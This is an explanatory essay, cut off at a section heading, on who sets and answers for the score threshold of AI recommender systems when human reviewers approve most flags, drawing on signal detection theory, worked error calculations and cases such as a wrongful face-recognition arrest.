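# Who sets the decision threshold when people mostly approve an AI system's recommendations

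## Scores, thresholds and the person who approves

Many organisations have more cases than their staff can examine, so they use an AI system to decide which ones people should look at. A hospital may use one to pick out patients who are developing an infection, a bank to pick out fraudulent payments, and a police force to find a suspect's face in a database of photographs. Such a system, a *recommender*, gives every case a score and recommends action on those above a cut-off. A person then approves or rejects each recommendation, and is formally the one who decides. But if that person approves nearly everything, the cut-off largely determines who is treated, investigated or arrested, and which mistakes are made, so it matters who chose it and who is accountable for it.

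In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after face recognition software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

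A match of this kind usually involves several parties. A developer builds software that compares the suspect's image with each photograph in a database and scores how alike the two faces are. The system reports a match when the score is above the *operating threshold*. The developer may set a default threshold, which the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system on real cases, here the police department) may change. The software may also let the officer who runs the search adjust the threshold, or a legislature or regulator may fix it by rule. A photograph that scores above the threshold produces a *flag*, a recommendation to act. The flag goes to a *reviewer*, in Osorio's case the detective, who can look for other evidence before anyone makes an arrest.

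According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy treated a match only as a lead, but the detective did not adequately verify Osorio's identity. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The policy, the complaint and the ruling all concern the detective, the last person in the chain. In a search that uses a threshold, whoever set it had already decided how similar two faces must be before a detective receives a name.

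The European Union's AI Act divides the duties for human oversight along the same chain. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the developer (the Act's "provider") is responsible for the system's design, and the deployer for organising the oversight and assigning it to people with the necessary skill.

### Four outcomes

A case either is or is not what the system looks for, and the system either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate them with breast cancer screening, where the score is the estimated probability that a woman has cancer. With a threshold of .05, the test in their example flags 80 per cent of the women who have cancer and 20 per cent of those who do not. Lowering the threshold to .02 raises these rates to 95 and 50 per cent. The table applies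 the rates to 2,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, which is a larger share than ordinary screening would find but keeps the counts readable.

| Outcome | Cancer? | Flag? | Threshold .05 | Threshold .02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | yes | yes | 80 | 95 |
| Miss | yes | no | 20 | 5 |
| False alarm | no | yes | 380 | 950 |
| Correct rejection | no | no | 1,520 | 950 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that truly are what the system looks for, here 100 in 2,000, or 5 per cent. The *hit rate* (also called sensitivity) is the share of true cases that the system flags, which is 80 in 100 at the stricter threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of the other cases that it flags, which is 380 in 1,900 at that threshold. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. It is much lower than a reader would expect from the hit rate or the word "accurate". At the stricter threshold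 80 of 460 flags are correct, or 17 per cent, and at the more lenient one 95 of 1,045 are, or 9 per cent.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the system. If only 10 of the 2,000 women had cancer, the same test at the stricter threshold would produce 8 hits and 398 false alarms, a precision of 2 per cent. Swets and colleagues mention an extreme case, a detector of plastic explosives in luggage with a hit rate of .95 and a false-alarm rate of .05. Because almost no luggage contains explosives, one estimate for the US aviation regulator was five million false alarms for every hit.

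### Two distributions and a cut-off

Signal detection theory explains why the errors take this form. Engineers developed it in the 1940s and 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists then used it to study perception and judgment. True cases and other cases produce overlapping scores, so no threshold removes both misses and false alarms. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease associated with high pressure in the eye. In their simplified version, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. A threshold at 30 misses the diseased eyes below it and raises a false alarm for the healthy eyes above it. Lowering it to 20 finds more of the diseased eyes but also flags more of the healthy ones.

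Two separate things therefore determine how a recommender performs. One is *discrimination*, how well it tells true cases from others, which depends on how far apart the two distributions lie. If both are bell-shaped and equally wide, a single number captures it: d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between their averages in standard deviations. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula for getting it from observed rates:

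d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone can move the threshold without changing d′.

In the screening example, d′ is nearly the same at both thresholds. It is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68, at .05 and 1.64 − 0, or 1.64, at .02. The lenient threshold of .02 finds 15 more of every 100 cancers because it allows more false alarms, not because the test is better.

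The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a system's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the system flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Better discrimination lifts the whole curve, so that each hit rate comes with fewer false alarms, but somebody still has to pick a point on it. In one experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists read mammograms first in their usual way and then, months later, with a checklist of features and a statistical estimate for each case. The aid raised their curve. At a false-alarm rate of .20, their hit rate went from .67 to .80. They could instead have kept the old hit rate and cut false alarms from .20 to .08. Which improvement patients would get depended on the threshold.

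### Why no threshold is neutral

It would be convenient if one point on the curve were simply the correct one, so that an engineer could find it and nobody would need to answer for it. There is a formula for the best threshold, but look at what goes into it. Leaving out some notation, Swets and colleagues give it as:

best S = (share of other cases ÷ base rate) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

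S describes the threshold by how many times more likely a score at that point is among true cases than among others. Each cost is how much worse it is to get that kind of case wrong than to get it right. The base rate is a fact, though often a poorly known one, whereas setting the costs requires a judgement about how much one kind of harm matters compared with another.

One can also work backwards from a threshold to the relative harm it assigns to the two errors. When the score is a probability, as in the screening example, it already accounts for the base rate, so flagging at .05 is the best policy only if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm (.95 ÷ .05), and flagging at .02 only if it is 49 times as bad. A threshold of .50, which gets the most cases right and sounds the most neutral, treats the two errors as equally bad, though few patients would agree that they are. This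 is what Swets and colleagues mean when they write that "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure".

But the implied ratio may not be one that anybody held. Early blood tests for HIV gave a continuous reading, and each manufacturer chose its own test's threshold. The US drug regulator approved the tests, but Swets and colleagues could find no published reason for any of the thresholds. Two widely used tests discriminated equally well but had quite different thresholds. One had a hit rate of .95 and a false-alarm rate of .17, and the other had rates of .92 and .05. The manufacturers had chosen the thresholds when the tests were used to screen donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. The thresholds did not change when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people, where a false alarm means telling someone that they may have HIV. They were also the same for groups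 with estimated infection rates from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000, although the best value of S falls from about 3,000 to nearly 1 over that range if the harm from each kind of error stays the same. One company turned down software that would have let physicians work out a threshold for their own patients.

So a threshold can imply a serious judgement about harm that nobody made, for instance when it is a default still in use after its original purpose has ended.

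There is still a cut-off when the decision is left to individual judgement. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks. Among the 121 who used ultrasound, some raised almost no false alarms and some flagged nearly everything. Each technician had a threshold, but nobody had coordinated them. A recommender with one fixed setting at least has the advantage of making the choice consistent and visible.

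### What the reviewer changes

The reviewer is a second detector, with their own discrimination and threshold. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI, separating how well overseers can detect errors from how ready they are to report one.

The easiest figure for organisations to count is the *override rate*, the share of all flags that the reviewer rejects. The approval rate is the remainder. The override rate is little help in judging whether the review does any good. That requires the *catch rate*, the share of wrong flags that the reviewer rejects, and the *wrongful override rate*, the share of correct flags that the reviewer rejects.

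Take the 460 flags at the stricter screening threshold, 380 of them wrong and 80 correct, and suppose that the reviewer rejects 46, an override rate of 10 per cent. If all 46 women are free of cancer, the catch rate is 12 per cent and the wrongful override rate is zero. If the reviewer rejects every tenth flag without looking, about 38 of the rejected flags will be wrong and 8 correct, and both rates are 10 per cent. If all 46 women have cancer, the catch rate is zero and the wrongful override rate is 58 per cent. The log shows the same 10 per cent each time. In general:

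override rate = (1 − precision) × catch rate + precision × wrongful override rate

That single equation has two unknowns, and often three, because a deployer may not know the precision either. To estimate them separately, someone has to find out which flags were wrong without relying on the reviewer's verdict, for instance by following up the cases or planting known errors in the work.

Judging a reviewer requires both the share of errors they catch and the share of correct recommendations they reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error and is useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about tests of how well people check an AI's work. A test that counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, so the paper's test also counts the true statements that people wrongly change.

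A careful reviewer can have a low override rate. If 98 flags in 100 are correct, a perfect reviewer rejects only two. Approving most flags can be sensible even when the recommender is mediocre. In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, the person and the machine discriminate equally well (d′ of 1 each) and use independent information, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. After an alert, the person should need much less evidence of their own to agree. If half of all cases are true, their figures imply that about 35 per cent of the flags are wrong, yet the best possible reviewer approves about 91 per cent of all flags and catches only a fifth of the wrong ones. If the machine is much better than the person, with a d′ of 2 against 1, the best they can achieve together is a d′ of about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing and makes the result worse by overriding too often.

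A high approval rate may reflect a good recommender, a reasonable division of labour, or *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. You can't tell which from the override rate. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases also can't correct a miss. The 20 women with cancer who scored below .05 never reach the reviewer, and whoever set the threshold at .05 instead of .02 kept 15 of them from being reviewed.

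The European Union's data protection supervisor counts human oversight as effective only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). That condition is hard to meet when the reviewer changes little, and setting the threshold still means deciding which errors to accept and who will bear them. One view is that the person who approves a flag is responsible for it, because they could have refused. Another is that whoever set the threshold, whether developer or deployer, is responsible, because that choice produced the pattern of errors. A third is that an outside authority should set or approve the threshold, because the choice trades harm to some people against harm to others and neither the approver nor the developer or deployer should make it alone.

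## How the threshold, the base rate and the overrides produce the errors

The number of errors each party's choice produces can largely be calculated from five rates: the base rate *p*, the system's hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, and the reviewer's wrongful override rate *a* (on correct flags) and catch rate *b* (on wrong flags).

### From the rates to the errors

Among the true cases, which are a share p of the total, the system flags H and the reviewer approves 1 − a of those flags. Among the others, which are 1 − p of the total, the system flags F and the reviewer approves 1 − b of those flags. So, as shares of all cases:

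final true positives = p × H × (1 − a)

final false positives = (1 − p) × F × (1 − b)

Nobody acts on the remaining true cases, either because they scored below the threshold or because the reviewer rejected the flag.

The precision of the flags before review is pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]. The override rate is an average of a and b, weighted by the shares of correct and wrong flags, so it lies between them. Someone who rejects 1 per cent of correct flags and 5 per cent of wrong ones will approve between 95 and 99 per cent of all flags at any base rate, even if the deployer moves the threshold a long way.

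Dividing the final true positives by the final false positives shows what the review does for precision:

odds that an approved flag is correct = odds that any flag is correct × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)

The odds here are the number of correct flags for each wrong one. Review improves them only if the reviewer rejects wrong flags at a higher rate than correct ones. If a equals b, the last fraction is 1 and the approved flags are no more reliable than unreviewed ones. A reviewer who decided by coin toss would look strict in the log, with an override rate of about 50 per cent. On average, this would halve both the false positives and the true positives, leaving precision unchanged.

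Other work on people who check machines uses the same pair of rates. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who takes AI advice as a detector trying to tell correct advice from incorrect. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads financial documents, recommends that evaluations report both how often reviewers accept the machine's errors and how often they change outputs that were right.

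### A worked example

Suppose a recommender with a d′ of 2.5 scores 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 (1 per cent) are true. A lenient threshold flags 10 per cent of the other 99,000. By the formula for d′, z(hit rate) = z(.10) + 2.5 = −1.28 + 2.5 = 1.22, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 89 per cent. For a strict threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the same calculation gives a hit rate of about 57 per cent. The lenient threshold produces 888 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, while the strict threshold produces 569 correct flags and 990 wrong ones.

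The example now adds two kinds of reviewer, with invented rejection rates. A near-automatic approver rejects 1 per cent of correct flags and 5 per cent of wrong ones (a = .01, b = .05). A diligent reviewer rejects 5 per cent of correct flags and 80 per cent of wrong ones (a = .05, b = .80). Only experiments can measure how often real reviewers catch wrong flags.

| | Lenient, near-automatic | Strict, near-automatic | Lenient, diligent | Strict, diligent |
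|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags to review | 10,788 | 1,559 | 10,788 | 1,559 |
| Approval rate | 95.3% | 96.5% | 26.2% | 47.4% |
| Final true positives | 880 | 563 | 844 | 540 |
| True cases nobody acts on | 120 | 437 | 156 | 460 |
| Final false positives | 9,405 | 940 | 1,980 | 198 |
| Share of approved flags that are correct | 9% | 37% | 30% | 73% |

With the near-automatic approver, tightening the threshold cuts false positives from about 9,400 to 940 but misses more than 300 true cases that the looser threshold caught. The approval rate changes by about one percentage point, so an auditor who had only the log of approvals and rejections could easily overlook a tenfold difference in the number of people wrongly treated, investigated or arrested.

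At the lenient threshold, the diligent reviewer overrides about 74 per cent of the flags, leaving 1,980 false positives and losing only 36 more true cases than the near-automatic approver. That is a much better trade-off than tightening the threshold, but someone has to examine 10,788 flags properly. At five minutes each, that takes about 900 hours, compared with 130 hours for the flags at the strict threshold. Diligence cannot make up for a strict threshold, because 431 of the 460 true cases that go without action in the last column never reached the reviewer.

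One can also treat the machine and the person as a single detector and compute d′ from their final rates. At the lenient threshold, the diligent reviewer raises d′ from 2.5 to about 3.1. With the near-automatic approver it is 2.48, so that person adds nothing to the pair's ability to tell true cases from others. The near-automatic approver is readier to approve, but must also be looking much less closely than the diligent reviewer or have much less to go on. Someone who could tell wrong flags from correct ones as well as the diligent reviewer, but was so reluctant to override that they rejected only 1 per cent of correct flags, would still catch 56 per cent of the wrong ones, while the near-automatic approver catches only 5 per cent.

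The base rate matters just as much and is just as hard to see in the log. With the same lenient threshold and near-automatic approver, if only 0.1 per cent of the cases are true, the approval rate is 95 per cent and fewer than one approved flag in a hundred is correct. If 10 per cent are true, the approval rate is 97 per cent and half of the approved flags are correct. Two deployers could therefore use the same software with the same setting and equally careful staff, see almost the same approval rate, and do very different amounts of harm.

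### The best threshold depends on the reviewer

The formula from Swets and colleagues for the best threshold has no reviewer in it. To add one, write C for the cost of a final false positive and M for the cost of a true case that nobody acts on. The average cost per case is:

cost = (1 − p) × F × (1 − b) × C + p × [1 − H × (1 − a)] × M

Loosening the threshold slightly raises F by a small amount and H by S times that amount, where S is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. This is the same S as in the earlier formula. A slight loosening adds only the cases that score right at the threshold, so the gain in hit rate for each unit of false-alarm rate depends on how much more common such scores are among true cases than among others. Each unit of F adds (1 − p)(1 − b)C to the cost, and the extra hits save p(1 − a)M × S. Loosening is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens when:

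best S = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [C × (1 − b)] ÷ [M × (1 − a)]

With no overrides, a and b are zero and the formula reduces to the one Swets and colleagues give, which they credit to 1954 work on signal detection. A higher S means a stricter threshold. A reviewer who catches most wrong flags makes false alarms less harmful, so the threshold can be less strict. A reviewer who overrides flags at random loses some true cases but does not change the best threshold.

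The ratio (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a) is 0.21 for the diligent reviewer and 0.96 for the near-automatic approver. If the setter expects the diligent reviewer but gets the near-automatic one, they aim for a slope about 4.6 times too low, so the threshold is far too lenient.

Suppose that missing a true case is 20 times as bad as a false positive. With the diligent reviewer, the best S is about 1.04, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent, so the lenient threshold in the example is almost exactly right. With the near-automatic approver, the best S is about 4.75, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent and a hit rate of 73 per cent. If that approver works at the lenient threshold anyway, the total harm is equivalent to about 11,800 false positives instead of 8,300, or roughly 40 per cent more. In that case the setter misjudged how the reviewer would behave, even if they weighed the two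 kinds of harm correctly.

For the near-automatic approver, the best threshold is almost the same as it would be if nobody reviewed the flags (an S of 4.95). A developer or deployer who chooses a lenient threshold because "a person checks every flag" is therefore relying on a particular catch rate, whether or not anyone has measured it. Some buyers do not seem to consider false alarms. According to Swets and colleagues, purchasers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning the false-alarm rate, and manufacturers complied. That would be reasonable only if pilots recognised every false warning and lost nothing by checking it.

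Checking does take time. If reviewing one flag costs K, the formula becomes:

best S = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [C × (1 − b) + K] ÷ [M × (1 − a) − K]

This holds as long as acting on a true case is worth more than the review it needs. If each review by the diligent person costs a fifth as much as a false positive, the best false-alarm rate in the example falls from about 10 to about 6 per cent. A near-automatic approver spends hardly any time on each flag, so K is close to zero. A deployer that tracks only staff hours would then have little reason to tighten the threshold, although this reviewer most needs a strict one.

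Time may also run out altogether, and then an average cost per flag does not describe the problem well. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies services with a fixed number of places, where a flag makes a person more likely to ask for one. In its example, the system ranks 100 people perfectly by need. One person in ten asks unprompted, and six in ten ask if flagged. Flagging the top 40 produces 30 requests on average. If there are 40 places, ten go unused, so it is best to flag the top 60. If there are only 10 places, handed out at random among those who ask, people with less need crowd out people with more, so it is best to flag only the top 30. A threshold chosen from the system's accuracy alone would be wrong in both cases.

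They also ran a simulation based on data from a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at eight New York hospitals. Commonly used thresholds served up to 40 per cent fewer true cases than the best threshold. A model that was slightly worse overall at telling true cases from others could do up to 22.8 per cent better than its rival when both ran at their best thresholds. For a hospital choosing between two products, the choice of threshold can therefore matter more than a small difference in advertised accuracy.

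This analysis holds a and b fixed as the threshold moves, but with real reviewers they may change too. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers usually set thresholds low because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. They also note that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore the warnings.

Finding the right setting also requires the base rate, the two costs and both of the reviewer's rates, and few people have all of this information. A developer can measure H and F on test data but seldom knows who will review the flags or how carefully. The reviewer knows more about the work, but Meyer and Sheridan conclude in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) that users often cannot identify the best setting either. Users react strongly to false positives and have trouble collecting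 the information they need. In the example, a reviewer at the lenient threshold sees 9,900 wrong flags and none of the 112 true cases below the threshold, so their experience would push them towards a stricter setting even if the lenient one were right.

### Why the two thresholds belong together

The reviewer's rates come partly from a threshold of their own, namely how much evidence against a flag they require before rejecting it. Peh and colleagues give the best such threshold for someone who checks an AI's work. Applied to flags, and leaving out the time that checking takes, the reviewer should reject when the evidence that they see is more typical of wrong flags than of correct ones by at least this factor:

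[precision ÷ (1 − precision)] × (M ÷ C)

The operating threshold affects precision, so it also affects what a good reviewer should do. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, the factor is about 1.8 at the lenient threshold and 11.5 at the strict one. At the lenient threshold, a reviewer who tells wrong flags from correct ones as well as the diligent reviewer does should set their own standard so that they catch about 84 per cent of the wrong flags and reject 7 per cent of the correct ones. At the strict threshold, they should catch only about 60 per cent and reject about 1 per cent. But a lower catch rate calls for a stricter operating threshold, which raises precision again. The best operating threshold and the best reviewer's standard therefore depend on each other, and one has to solve for both together.

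Meyer and Kuchar did this for a person who receives a yes-or-no alert and also examines each case independently. For each pair of abilities they tried different thresholds for the aid, worked out the person's best response to each, and kept the combination with the highest joint d′. When the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, the best joint value is about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, it raises the person from 1 to about 1.08. The figure of 2.06 for an aid at 2 and a person at 1 comes from the same calculation. A simple formula comes close to all their results:

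joint d′ ≈ √(person's d′² + aid's d′² − 0.3 × person's d′ × aid's d′)

Without the last term, the formula gives the highest d′ two detectors could reach by pooling all their evidence, which is 1.41 if each has a d′ of 1. The aid falls short of this because it gives the reviewer only a yes or a no, and its answer is the same for a case just above the threshold as for one far above it. Showing the score would recover some of the loss, at least for a reviewer who knew how to use it.

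These figures are upper limits. Trusting the alert too much moves the pair's performance towards what the aid could achieve alone, and trusting it too little moves it towards what the person could achieve alone. In experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give good aids too little weight and worthless ones too much. Their model also favours the person by assuming they can examine cases without an alert, whereas a reviewer who sees only flagged cases has fewer chances to help.

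The results also assume that the person and the aid have independent information. Among true cases, and separately among false ones, the machine's score must not help predict what the person will see. This condition is hard to meet. A detective who compares the same two photographs that the software compared fails it, because an innocent man who closely resembles the suspect is likely to fool both. Evidence that the man was somewhere else when someone presented the cheque is much closer to independent. Dependence does the most damage among the wrong flags. These are the cases that misled the machine, so a reviewer who relies on the same features will have a low catch rate on them, however conscientious they are. Meyer and Kuchar accept that people and aids will often have correlated information and that the real benefit will then be smaller.

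Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the same point with two radiologists in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* Radiologists who trained at the same institution and use the same rules of thumb tend to be wrong about the same scans, so combining their opinions may gain nothing. They would have more to gain if their expertise were complementary.

An organisation can make people's judgements somewhat more independent of the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* compares the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises the person, with one in which a person and the AI judge the case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. If each of the three is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the final decision is right about 90 per cent of the time. But two people looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake, so the real figure would probably be lower.

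The idea that designers should choose the machine's threshold with the person in mind is about forty years old. Wickens and Colcombe trace the study of teams of a person and a machine to Pollack and Madans in 1964, followed by Robert Sorkin and David Woods's detailed analysis, *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985). Sorkin and Woods considered automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts an operator who then investigates. They modelled the monitor and the operator as noisy channels with partly correlated information. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the monitor the best hit and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this does not give the best performance for the two together, and that designers could gain a great deal by taking the operator's workload into account.

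A diligent reviewer justifies a lenient threshold, provided the reviewer stays diligent however many flags arrive. Wickens and Colcombe report that Sorkin and Woods found that a person and a system together may do better than the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. In the example, the lenient threshold is best for a reviewer who can give 10,788 flags proper attention, which takes 900 hours. A deployer without that much staff time does not have such a reviewer.

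Some later work still takes the machine's threshold as given. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives how a person should respond to a system with a preset threshold, using one standard of evidence after an alert and another when there is no alert. This assumption fits many reviewers, who cannot change the threshold. But such a model can only show whether the person responded well to the threshold, so the choice of threshold needs a separate assessment.

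### Sending only the middle scores to people

With a single threshold, the reviewer has to look at every flag, even those the system is nearly certain about. Many organisations use two thresholds instead. Swets and colleagues describe law schools that compute an index for each applicant from grades and test scores. Applicants above an upper threshold are presumed admitted and those below a lower one are presumed rejected, unless something unusual turns up, and the admissions committee concentrates on the rest. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) applies similar reasoning to medical tests. A doctor should withhold treatment if disease is improbable enough, treat without testing if it is probable enough, and order the test only between the two thresholds. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is, just as the best operating threshold depends on the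 reviewer.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Murić and Minton, 2026) presents such a policy for AI systems whose scores are accurate probabilities. The system automatically acts on high scores and dismisses low ones, and people review the rest. To get as many cases right as possible, people should review those with scores closest to .50, where the system is most likely to be wrong. In simulations with 10,000 cases, of which people could review up to 20 per cent, the best pair of thresholds gave an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and hit rate) of about 0.93. Reviewing more cases brought smaller and smaller gains.

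The simulations assume a perfect reviewer, with a equal to 0 and b equal to 1, so every remaining error comes from a case that nobody reviewed. With an imperfect reviewer, the gain from review is smaller and can become a loss. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested several policies for deciding when to send a case to an expert. Their system predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon on a given day. They show that sending cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on those cases than the system is. In one test the break-even point was about 93 per cent, so an expert who was right 90 per cent of the time would have made the results worse.

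The costs matter as much here as they do with one threshold. Yu and colleagues suppose that, compared with a review, missing a harmful day costs 100 times as much and a false alarm three times as much. With a perfect reviewer and accurate probabilities, their rule sends every day with a probability of harm between 1 and 67 per cent to the expert, a band far from symmetrical around 50 per cent. More review does not always lower the total cost. One older rule of thumb in their comparison sent 75 per cent of days to the expert and had about twice the total cost of a well-chosen automatic threshold with no review.

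In the worked example, suppose the system acts without review on every case above the strict threshold, and the diligent reviewer sees only those between the strict and lenient thresholds. This avoids 1,559 reviews. If the reviewer's rates stay the same, it also saves 28 true cases that they would have wrongly rejected, but lets through 792 false positives that they would have caught. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, the change is worthwhile only when the burden of a review is more than about a seventh of the harm from a false positive.

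A second threshold reduces the reviewer's work, but somebody then has to decide which people the system may act against without anyone's approval. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a procedure for this decision. The organisation first sets limits on the losses it will tolerate, including those from reviewers' own mistakes, and on the number of reviews its staff can do. It then looks for a threshold that meets every limit on one set of cases and tests it on another. If no threshold meets the limits, the system is not fit to act alone, and the organisation may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

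## The view that the person who approves is responsible

The ruling in Osorio's case was about what the detective did with the match, and official accounts of recommenders also usually place responsibility on the person who acts on the recommendation. British police use face recognition software to search a national database of custody photographs. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, denies that this is automated decision making. Its factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), says that "police officers and trained operators will always make the decisions" about suggested matches. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that a trained user and an investigating officer look at every potential match. She said they must treat it as "intelligence rather than evidence" and pursue other lines of enquiry before anyone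 acts.

Live facial recognition cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer reviews each alert before deciding whether to approach the person, according to the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition technology guidance published*. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing quoted in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), supports the cameras provided there are legal safeguards, independent oversight and "a real police officer making the final decision a human one".

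Liu and Wu (2026) write in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* that the main burden of liability in medicine often falls on the individual clinician. They refer to the traditional "captain of the ship" doctrine, under which the doctor in charge answers for the patient's care. Green (2021) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that "meaningful human control" has wide support as a principle in debates about autonomous weapons, but that there is no consensus on what it requires.

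### The case for it

A reviewer considers one person at a time, whereas whoever sets a threshold chooses a rule for thousands of people they will never see. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that no algorithm can allow for every condition it will meet, so somebody has to notice when a case is unusual. A detective could discover Osorio's alibi, but the software could not, whatever its threshold.

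The reviewer often holds the legal power to act as well. A British officer who receives a live camera alert must personally have reasonable grounds before making an arrest. Neither the software company nor whoever set the threshold can do that for the officer. A reviewer who approves a recommendation they could have refused has made a choice.

On this view, a threshold only decides which cases people review. Police already act on tips from the public, many of them wrong, and a detective who arrests someone on an unchecked tip can't blame the caller. A lenient threshold produces more good and bad leads, and the bad ones waste some time but harm nobody if officers check each lead before acting on it. A strict threshold leaves some offenders unexamined, which no reviewer can correct. Someone who holds this view therefore has reasonable grounds to prefer a lenient threshold.

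Another argument is that people who will have to answer for a wrong approval have a reason to make the effort to check. If the blame moved to the developer or the deployer, a busy reviewer might see little reason to spend five minutes on a flag instead of five seconds. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software that plans cancer treatment, lists emphasizing human accountability as one possible remedy for automation bias.

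### What has to be true for it to hold

The argument assumes that the review works, which requires the reviewer to have enough time for every flag and information that the system did not use. An AI-generated explanation does not count as such information. Peh and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

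The reviewer must also be free to refuse. A formal right may not be enough, because workplaces treat algorithms as legitimate authorities. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, argue that this puts people under social pressure to conform, whether or not they believe the algorithm's judgment is better. Reviewers also have to know which decisions are theirs, and they do not always know. After auditing police use of face recognition, Britain's data protection regulator called for clearer senior accountability and for staff to understand their roles and responsibilities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

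Above all, the catch rate must be far higher than the wrongful override rate, and how much higher depends on the threshold. Suppose an organisation wants 95 per cent of approved flags to be correct, and its reviewer rejects 5 per cent of correct flags. The reviewer must then catch about 97 per cent of wrong flags at the strict threshold in the worked example, and more than 99.5 per cent at the lenient one. A lenient threshold is therefore harmless only if the reviewer is nearly perfect. Reviewers who do real detective work may come close, since an alibi or an address 300 miles away can rule someone out completely, but those who only look again at the same two photographs will not.

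Being a lead can itself harm a person. British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Even if every condition holds, the view covers only wrong approvals and wrong rejections, because a reviewer can't answer for the true cases below the threshold.

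### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A recurring blockage in the pipes had set off the accident. Managers had known about the blockage for weeks and had chosen not to shut the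 reactor down. News reports in the following weeks blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not failed.

Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that attention to those mistakes hid the people who had decided what the operators could see and do. A reviewer is in a similar position when someone else chooses the threshold, the number of flags per shift and the information on the screen.

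This argument is weaker for some reviewers. The operators at Three Mile Island had to interpret several alarms at once using misleading instruments. A detective with a possible match has one decision to make, usually has days to make it, and can check the match by phone. Having no control over the software does not excuse the detective from checking. But someone who must clear a flag every few seconds, using only what the machine displays, is in a position much closer to that of Elish's operators. Her cases show that people can blame the wrong person, but she chose them to illustrate that pattern, so they can't show how common it is.

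### Green's critique of oversight policies

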